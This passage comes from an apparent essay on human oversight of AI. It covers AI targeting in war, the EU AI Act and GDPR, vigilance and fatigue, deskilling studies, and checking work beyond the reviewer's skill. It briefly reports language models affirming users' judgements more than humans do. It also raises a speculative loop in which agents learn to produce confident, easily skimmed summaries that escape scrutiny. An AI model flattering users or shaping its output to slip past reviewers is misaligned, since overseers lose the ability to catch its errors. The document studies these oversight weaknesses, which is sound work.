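An officer who approves a strike has to judge whether the target is what the intelligence describes and whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. AI can now suggest targets much faster than people used to find them. According to Tech Brew, a former chief of staff of Israel's military said that one AI system could generate about 100 targets per day, compared with about 50 per year previously.

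The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) repeats reports that intelligence staff using Lavender, an Israeli system that held information on thousands of Palestinians, sometimes spent only 20 seconds verifying a target. One person the newspaper interviewed put the system's error rate at 10%. If both figures are right, someone working at that speed would check 180 targets an hour, about 18 of them wrong. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm a name, but it is hardly enough to find out who else is in the building. These figures come from press reports and an interview, so they are weaker evidence than military records.

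More official information is available about the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data, helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* states that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before. After three weeks, the pace was 300 to 500 targets a day (Al-Monitor, 2026).

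A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that is not how long people spent reviewing each one, because many people work at once and planners draw on databases of possible targets. Defense One (2026) reports that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target. The admiral in charge of the campaign has said that AI lets planners do hours or days of work in seconds. Neither the policy nor the pace shows how carefully people examined the AI's suggestions or how often they rejected one. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned early in the war that it was unclear exactly how, and how much, US forces were using Maven and other AI tools.

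On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab. UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times said it killed at least 168 people, including more than 100 children under 12. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that old intelligence still showed the building as part of a neighbouring Iranian base, although a barrier had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016.

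AI's role in this is uncertain. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven or other AI had identified the school as a target. Defense One infers that Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate it. That is plausible, but the error in the data was years old, and a slower process using the same data could have repeated it. Extra time would have helped only if a reviewer had used it to check other sources, such as recent satellite images or the school's website.

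The officer's other question, about harm to civilians, depended on the same missing fact. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation. Even if the target list had included only the installation, nobody could have properly weighed the risk of striking it without knowing that children were next door.

A US intelligence analyst flagged in 2019 that the building had changed, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the note went unseen, and the relevant computer systems didn't communicate with each other. A more attentive person at the end of the process might still not have found the note.

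This kind of failure supports the relational account of oversight in *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026), which argues that the quality of oversight depends less on one person's dealings with a machine than on relationships between people. Banks says users of an AI system need contact with their colleagues, its developers and the people it affects. AI can weaken these relationships, because someone who gets a confident answer has less reason to ask a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did. Michigan's fraud system also fits this account, since its questionnaires went to mailboxes that claimants often didn't check.

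Banks offers a theory but doesn't test whether stronger relationships improve oversight. The effect probably depends on which relationships are strengthened. The professionals interviewed after the hiring and lending experiment saw themselves as representing their employers, and that loyalty made them less willing to challenge a policy they considered unfair.

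## What the law requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act places its oversight duties mainly on providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them, rather than on individual overseers. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign suitable people to the job. An overseer who misses an error has broken neither article, although the provider or deployer may have.

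The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties but left the wording on oversight unchanged. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used for listed sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The delays are sixteen and twelve months respectively, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). One of the European Commission's main reasons for the delays was that technical standards were not finished.

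A company can't avoid the duties for high-risk AI systems by adding a human reviewer. Draft European Commission guidelines from May 2026 state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). An employer that builds its own AI agent to sift CVs can become a provider as well as a deployer, and then has both sets of duties.

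*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points to a narrow exception from Article 14 for some systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Software that checks a teacher's past grades for odd patterns might qualify. Providers decide for themselves whether the exception applies, and it sets no standard for what the reviewer must do. A teacher who changes a grade because the software flagged it may be showing the automation bias that Article 14 warns about, but the article would not apply.

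### Five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to a recruiter whose software ranks job applicants.

| The overseer must be able to | What this means for the recruiter | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know which kinds of applicant it ranks badly, and notice when its rankings change | The recruiter sees one vacancy at a time |
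| Remain aware of automation bias | Notice when a good opinion of an applicant comes from the ranking and not the CV | People can't easily observe this in themselves |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 is a probability or a position relative to other applicants | The score doesn't show what the software ignored |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Form a separate view of an applicant and act on it | This takes time, evidence and the employer's permission |
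| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Recognise that a fault affects many applicants and halt the ranking | Somebody has to carry on hiring without it |

The first ability requires somebody to know the system's limits. That is realistic for software with one fixed task, because the provider can measure how often it is wrong and for whom. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that it is much less realistic for general-purpose AI. If a police officer asks a language model to summarise a witness statement, for example, the summary might be misleading even if every sentence in it is true. There is no agreed measure of a correct summary, so the provider has no simple error rate to pass on. A police force could still test the model on its own witness statements, but Relins and Birks warn that results from one setting are weak evidence of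 how the model will perform in another.

The second ability is the most unusual. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found nothing in its history to explain why it names only this one. The wording is also weak, since people can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it. The physicians in Pakistan, for example, scored much lower with flawed advice despite their training. A provider could try to comply by displaying a warning that users may trust the system too much. Laux and Ruschemeier think this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and a warning that changes nothing does not provide it. Their reading seems better, but no court has tested it because the duties do not apply yet.

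Because Article 14 names only automation bias, it may also lead providers to make overseers too distrustful of AI output. A provider worried about the article could design the system to present its output as uncertain, so that overseers reject more of it. Mistaken rejections would harm the deployer and anyone wrongly turned down as a result. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may accept such mistakes in order to keep decisions in human hands. That is defensible for a prison sentence, but harder to defend for a medical scan, where the patient mainly wants the right answer.

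The verbs in the fourth ability describe different tasks. A recruiter can disregard a ranking before making a decision, override it by choosing someone else, or reverse a rejection that has already gone out, which is possible only while the job is still open. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has a separate clause for each of these tasks.

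Stopping a system can also be dangerous. If an insulin pump switches off, the patient gets no insulin, so the person who stops it needs to know what will happen next. Article 14 therefore requires a halt "in a safe state". AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, adds in its non-binding guide that the deployer may need a continuity plan so that the work the system supported can resume.

The law is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, two reviewers whose errors are independent would both confirm only 1%, but two who are fooled by the same lookalikes would still both confirm 10%. The rule helps most when the reviewers don't see each other's answers, though they may still make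 the same mistakes because they are looking at the same two photographs. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst damage.

### Competence, training, authority and support

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

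Overseers may have formal authority to change an algorithm's decision but be unable to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but the EU data protection supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

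Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch between the two articles. Only the provider has an explicit duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, yet many of its causes, such as tiredness and workload, depend on the deployer. They argue that the "competence, training and support" in Article 26 should include whatever a deployer can do about the bias. Some companies seem to do much less. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that teams asked to document their human oversight often point to an organisational chart. A chart can show who is responsible, but not how much time that person has for each case.

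### When a human step counts

The AI Act is concerned with whether a person can influence a decision, while European data protection law depends more on whether a person did. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. An organisation that can show a human made the decision avoids Article 22, so it has a strong reason to include a person in the process.

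The EU's Court of Justice limited this strategy in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gave lenders scores predicting whether people would repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after seeing a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

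Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from the judgment that a bank could meet Articles 14 and 26, with a trained employee who had full power to approve the loan, and the decision could still count as automated because the score determined it in practice. The *TechDispatch* similarly recommends, as practical advice and not as a legal interpretation, that an organisation treat a system as if it were deciding by itself where people rely heavily on its recommendations.

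An employee who follows a score closely is not always careless. One who examines every application and agrees with an excellent score 98% of the time will leave much the same record as one who never opens a file. The court's test sensibly protects applicants in both cases, since the score settles the outcome either way. But a bank can't use the test to judge whether its employee's review is any good.

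The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adopts a similar idea. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

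The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already said in AI guidance written under the earlier law that reviewers should be active participants and not a "token gesture". They need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and they should weigh it against all the available data and other relevant factors. This is the analyst's work of combining an output with other evidence. Even a conscientious bank employee can't do it if they see only the score and a button marked "confirm".

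### When a doctor has to decide

Some laws specify who must make a decision and what that person must consider. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has applied since 2025 to health insurers that use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on those grounds. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may do so. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

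Requiring a reviewer to consider specific evidence is a real improvement on requiring only a signature. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A fairly simple program had compared each diagnosis with a list of approved procedures and passed the mismatches to the doctors. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. If the figure is right, licensed doctors formally decided each case but can't have read the patients' histories. A rule that only required a doctor's decision might have allowed this, but California's current wording would make it very hard to defend.

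The law still doesn't set a minimum review time or require insurers to measure how often their doctors overlook a wrong recommendation. It protects patients mainly against refusals and lets software approve treatment without a doctor, which makes sense if wrongly withholding care is worse than wrongly paying for it. This leaves doctors with the contested cases, like the claims officer who receives only the hard ones.

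### Human judgement over weapons

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the main rule is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop for every shot. American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible standard that depends on the weapon and the situation.

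This allows a commander to exercise judgement entirely in advance. A commander might choose an area and a time, then release a weapon that selects its own targets there. The commander has to predict what the weapon will treat as a target and who else might enter the area, rather than judge whether a particular vehicle is military. This may be harder, because the prediction covers situations nobody has seen yet. To support this judgement, the directive requires that weapons undergo realistic tests and have controls that trained operators can readily understand.

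International rules are at an earlier stage. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. On 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The article says that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. It also says that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and that Russia has also resisted binding rules. Any text will have to settle whether a person must judge each attack or may do so in advance.

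### Who has to prove that oversight works

Under the AI Act, the provider has to document that its system meets Article 14, and for most of the listed uses it assesses its own compliance. The deployer has to assign suitable people, but Article 26 does not explicitly require it to measure how many errors they catch. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An organisation could therefore document its oversight fully without knowing whether it is effective.

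*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes regulators' choice between checklists, which are cheap but may miss whether oversight is effective, and experiments with real overseers, which are more informative but expensive and specific to one setting. A regulator could start with the logs. If a recruiter rejected 200 applicants in 40 minutes, they spent an average of 12 seconds on each, too little to read a CV properly. Laux and Ruschemeier likewise suggest that experts could examine time stamps for signs of inattention. Logs are better evidence of bad oversight than of good oversight, since a long pause may only mean that the recruiter had stepped away.

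Proving bias in a single decision is close to impossible. A recruiter who followed a bad recommendation may have been biased or may have reached the same wrong view independently. Often nobody knows the right answer either. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a case where a provider counts its system as fair if the selection rate for a minority group is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and the software selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer has to decide whether the gap reflects discrimination or chance, and EU discrimination law does not bind them to the provider's threshold.

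Planted errors avoid both problems, because the tester knows the right answers and can use many cases. AESIA recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode. In its example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice and correct it. An overseer who caught 14 out of 14 planted errors would have shown, with 95% confidence, that they catch at least about 80% of errors of that kind. The test would also have to include correct outputs, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

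AESIA wants deployers to use this mode only in test environments, since a planted error in live use could hurt someone. But people may be more alert during a test than during normal work. Anthropic's approval experiment suggests a compromise, because it changed the command that testers saw but not the one the computer would run. A benefits office could insert invented claimants into the normal queue and intercept the decisions before any payment. Regulators could ask for the results and the normal logs, which AESIA says should record both the system's proposal and the person's final action.

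### Whether the duties can be met

Green argued that policies require oversight that people can't provide, and much of the evidence on automation bias supports this. The *TechDispatch* adds that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect a person to catch its mistakes. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by setting separate requirements for accuracy and robustness. Article 14 treats oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after the provider has met those requirements, so a provider can't lawfully use a human reviewer to excuse a system that fails them.

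Defenders of Article 14 can also argue that it will mainly affect design. Since the provider must make effective oversight possible, evidence that trained people can't oversee a system counts against the product as well as the people. To comply, the provider may have to show where an output came from, make it reversible, or slow the system down. Those changes would be useful even if overseers remained fallible. Banks accepts that such features can help, but objects that Article 14 concentrates on one person's dealings with one system and neglects the colleagues, developers and affected people who shape that person's judgement.

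The defence is convincing only if regulators treat "effectively" as something to test. If they accept a warning label and a stop button, providers will have little reason to do more. The Commission planned to publish guidelines in 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers, according to the European Office of Cyprus's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The draft standard may matter even more, because if it is officially adopted, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

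DIN published the draft in August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October. It includes a clause on testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the awareness that Article 14 mentions. Other clauses cover reaction time and overloaded overseers, and one covers systems where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The final wording of that clause could determine whether a provider has to slow such a system down or may sell it as it is and have people review the results afterwards.

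## What oversight work does to attention and skill

Overseeing AI may make people less alert and less competent, even when the law requires employers to appoint overseers who are alert and competent. Attention falls during a long watch, and supervising several AI tools can leave people mentally tired. People who let AI do a task may also lose the skill they need to check it, or never learn it. The evidence on attention is the oldest and strongest.

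### Attention during a long watch

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth, whose work Bainbridge drew on, to investigate suspicions that radar operators became less attentive during a watch. Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a large dial. Its pointer made a short jump about once a second and, rarely and at irregular intervals, a double jump. Participants watched for two hours and pressed a button whenever they saw a double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. The results led to much shorter shifts for radar operators.

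A double jump is as easy to see in the second hour as in the first, so the change must be in the person watching. Psychologists disagree about what changes. Boredom theories hold that the task demands so little that people start responding automatically and their thoughts drift. Exhaustion theories hold that staying ready for a rare signal is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them.

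Some of the evidence favours exhaustion. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that attention falls further when the task is more demanding, and that lack of sleep seems to make this worse. People also find such tasks tiring and stressful. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, early boredom theories, which blamed low arousal, could not explain this, although later ones based on mind-wandering can. The disagreement matters in practice because giving the watcher a second task should help if the problem is boredom but do harm if it is exhaustion. Shorter watches make sense under either explanation.

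*Examining the Role of Task Requirements* notes that this kind of work is becoming more common as technology leaves people with supervisory control. But Mackworth's results apply most directly to someone watching a system that runs by itself, such as a safety driver in a self-driving car. An AI agent that requests approval stops and waits, so its user will see the request but may miss what is wrong with it. In Anthropic's approval experiment, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. This resembles Mackworth's result but may have more to do with habit.

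People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. In a laboratory task similar to airport baggage screening, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when fewer than one in a hundred did. Suppose that someone checking 1,000 AI outputs missed errors at these rates. If 100 outputs were wrong, they would catch 84 and miss 16. If a better AI produced only about 10 wrong outputs, they would catch 7 and miss 3. Fewer errors would get through with the better AI, even though the person would miss a larger share of them, but the same amount of reading would catch only 7 errors instead of 84. The real rates for reading text or code may be quite different.

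### Fatigue

Mackworth's participants watched one dial, whereas many office workers now move between several AI tools. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers for the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Their article, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that 14% of the workers who used AI said they had experienced it. These workers described a buzzing feeling or mental fog, with headaches, slower decisions and difficulty focusing.

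People with intensive oversight duties reported more strain than those with lighter duties, and the workers most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents. Most of Lee and colleagues' participants reported less effort on particular tasks. The two findings are compatible, because someone can spend less effort on each task and still end the day exhausted from keeping track of more of them.

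The survey asked whether people had ever felt this way, so 14% is not the share who feel it in a normal week. The question also required people to decide whether AI was the cause. Without a similar question about email or meetings, it is hard to tell whether 14% is a lot. Heavy oversight may cause fatigue, but the survey shows only a correlation. One of the researchers told Axios that the problem was appearing among people seen as very high performers, who may have taken on more work of every kind. BCG advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in problems that better management could solve.

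Workers who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks had lower burnout scores. Burnout is a longer-term state of exhaustion, negative feelings about the job and reduced effectiveness caused by chronic stress at work. According to the researchers' article, the benefit did not extend to mental fatigue, although Axios reported that replacing routine tasks can reduce brain fry too. Mental fatigue may not have fallen because routine tasks, though dull, give people a rest from harder thinking.

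Oversight can be unpleasant even when there is little of it. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course gave its 159 students an AI learning assistant, and each tutor had to read at least five of the students' conversations with it every week and comment on how it had behaved. The tutors found the work manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they did it, but they described it as tiring, boring and "like a chore". One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

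Most of the tutors also did not know whether their comments changed anything. The comments had little effect because the lecturer wanted to assess their quality before letting them influence what students saw. The team used them to revise the assistant's instructions only once, in week 9. Practice alone did not make most of the tutors feel more competent. Between weeks 5 and 9, only one tutor's rating of their own mastery of the task rose.

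In week 9 the researchers also added five features to the tutors' software, including a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing interesting ones with other tutors. The tutors liked both, and seven of the eight then gave higher ratings for mastery, but they still did not know whether individual comments mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that interface design can't make up for a missing link between an overseer's interventions and the system's behaviour. That seems right, although the study was small and can't show which changes helped, because they were all made at once.

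### Whether doctors lose skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

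Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, and the researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The nineteen doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that doctors had come to rely on AI and were less motivated and focused without it.

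The study was observational, so another change at the same time, such as a heavier workload, may explain the result. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they look for growths. Zhou also doubts that the statistical adjustments removed all the differences between the two groups of patients.

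Examinations with AI in the second period had a detection rate of 25.3%, higher than on AI-free days but lower than before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may therefore have overstated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors who had already become worse at working without it. But the figure also fits a simpler explanation, in which extra workload or a different mix of patients lowered detection on all days and AI made up for part of the loss.

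The doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months merely because time had passed. Doctors this experienced are also unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like, so if AI did cause the fall, it probably changed how carefully they looked.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after it was removed. The trial recorded the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

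| | Before AI | With AI | After AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After AI was removed, neither group's detection differed significantly from its starting level. The odds of finding a polyp were 1.03 times their original level for the less experienced doctors (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34) and 0.93 times for the experienced ones (0.76 to 1.12). In Poland, the corresponding figure for adenomas was 0.69, below both confidence intervals. Polyp and adenoma detection are different measures, but the Norwegian results make a lasting loss of that size unlikely.

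The trial could still have missed a smaller loss. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so the beginners' growing experience could have hidden some harm. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, a hospital that gives up its software has less to worry about than one whose software fails for a day. The Norwegian paper also cites a three-year study in which detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced, though the doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

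### People who never learn the skill

A beginner who relies on AI may never acquire the skills that an experienced doctor could lose through lack of practice. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers, most of them experienced in Python but all new to Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a random half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

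The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap the researchers report as 17%, and was not significantly faster. The largest gap was on debugging questions. The group without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves, which probably taught them how to debug.

The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
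|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

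The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33% on the quiz, and the 12 in the last three about 69%. Those who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who handed over everything. Asking questions may not explain the higher scores, because people chose their own approach, and those who wanted to understand the library might have learned more with any tool. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people remembered a month later.

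Larger trials have found similar effects in other subjects. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Access to GPT-4 raised scores in mathematics practice by 48%, but students who had used it scored 17% lower than a control group in a later exam without it. A version designed to guide students largely prevented this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

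Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 adults. Two of the experiments used fraction problems. In the second of these, which was better controlled, some participants had an AI assistant for 11 problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for participants who worked without AI throughout. In the AI group, those who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who said they asked for hints or clarification solved 76%.

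People probably became less willing to work through a problem, which is the explanation Liu and colleagues also favour. Fifteen minutes is too short for adults to forget fractions. In the first experiment, people who had lost the AI skipped more problems than the control group. In the second, the overall difference in skipping could have been chance, but those who had asked for answers skipped more. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so an overseer with something at stake might try harder.

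Not every experiment found harm. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had used AI in a game did about as well without it as people who had never had it. Among the AI users, those who had most often explained their thinking to it did better, though they may have been keener players from the start. The AI users also rated their unassisted success more highly than the group without AI did, despite having no reliable advantage. This could be a problem for oversight, because people who overestimate their skill have little reason to practise or ask for help.

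### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues combine several of these concerns when they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Reliable oversight requires judgement, knowledge of the task and awareness of what the AI agent is doing. As the agent does more, its user has fewer chances to look for evidence, consider alternatives and practise the task. The user's judgement then weakens, and they approve more work without proper scrutiny. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users will examine its work even less.

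The experiments support part of this argument by showing that people who hand a task to AI can learn less or try less hard afterwards. But most tested people who used AI to get a task done, which is not always the same as overseeing AI. Radiologists who still read every scan in full, for example, keep in practice. One of the tutors said that reviewing the assistant's conversations was useful for reflecting on how they helped students themselves. The harm is probably greatest where people oversee the task instead of doing it, and mainly approve what the AI did.

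The last step, in which the next version learns from careless approvals, is more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential feedback loop but do not measure it. Developers could weaken the loop by checking the quality of approved work before training on it.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge the results of search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect people to adapt less easily, but they don't show that people will fail. Experienced users of Claude Code supervise it differently from beginners, though not necessarily better.

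Another objection is that some lost skills no longer matter. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet can forget long division without the accounts getting worse. Shen and Tamkin accept this for some parts of programming, and they left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because remembering exact syntax matters less when AI can supply it. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts instead, because people need these skills to supervise code written by AI. The AI group's largest deficit was in debugging, so the objection does little to weaken their result.

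In colonoscopy, a fall in doctors' unassisted detection of adenomas does patients little harm if the software is always available and doctor and software together find as many adenomas as before. It matters if the software fails, or if the hospital relies on the doctor to notice what the software misses. The hospital would therefore need to measure both how well doctors perform with the software and how often they catch its mistakes.

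### Where future overseers will come from

Today's overseers mostly learned their field by doing the work that AI is now taking over. Law, medicine and programming could therefore be relying on skills that the next generation of overseers won't have, as Bainbridge suspected of automated plants. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use agents from the start may never develop the basic skills that expertise depends on.

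A shortage of senior specialists could take a long time to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 seniors, who each spend eight years as a junior and then 25 years in a senior post. About 40 seniors retire each year, so employers hire 40 juniors a year to replace them. If AI takes over most of the juniors' work and employers cut hiring to 10 a year, the number of seniors stays at 1,000 for the next eight years, because the juniors already in training keep qualifying. It then falls by 30 a year, reaching 700 after another ten years. An employer who noticed the problem when it first appeared would need another eight years to train a replacement.

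The profession may need fewer than 1,000 seniors by then. If AI lets each of them handle twice as many cases, 500 would be enough. But employers have to decide now how many juniors to hire, without knowing how good AI will be when those juniors qualify.

Employers also have less reason to pay for training once AI does the routine work. A junior who drafts contracts or fixes simple bugs earns back part of the cost of being taught. If the work is useful only as training, the employer bears the full cost and may then lose the trained junior to a competitor. Companies sometimes pay anyway, as Pony.ai does for its new remote assistants, but they take far less time to train than a surgeon, and the company needs them soon.

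Bastani and colleagues' guided version suggests that beginners can learn while using AI if the work is designed for learning. The less experienced doctors in Norway found more polyps with AI and were no worse after its removal. But each had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and most did about 100 more without AI in its first phase. Their results are therefore better evidence about adding AI once somebody has learned the basics than about learning with it from the first day.

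## Overseeing work the overseer could not do alone

Even an overseer who stays alert and keeps every skill may have to check work they could not have produced. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, written by an unreleased AI model. A mathematician who read one paper a week would need almost 14 years to finish, and few mathematicians could follow the papers outside their own field.

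If AI is only faster than its reviewers, they could find any particular error but can't look at everything, so more reviewers would help. Adding reviewers of the same ability helps much less if AI is better than they are, because a person can study an output for hours and still not know whether it is right. When the person and the AI disagree, the person is more often wrong, as the physicians answering dermatology questions were.

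### An argument from policing

Relins and Birks argue that human oversight makes sense for AI with one narrow task but often not for general-purpose AI. An officer who gets a match from face recognition software doesn't have to check how the software compared the faces. The officer adds other knowledge, such as the fact that the suspect was in prison that day. But a language model that analyses a case file does the officer's own part of the work. To find an error in its analysis, the officer must already know the correct analysis or work it out, which means "replicating the very work the system was introduced to perform". They conclude that a police force can't have both the full time savings and full oversight.

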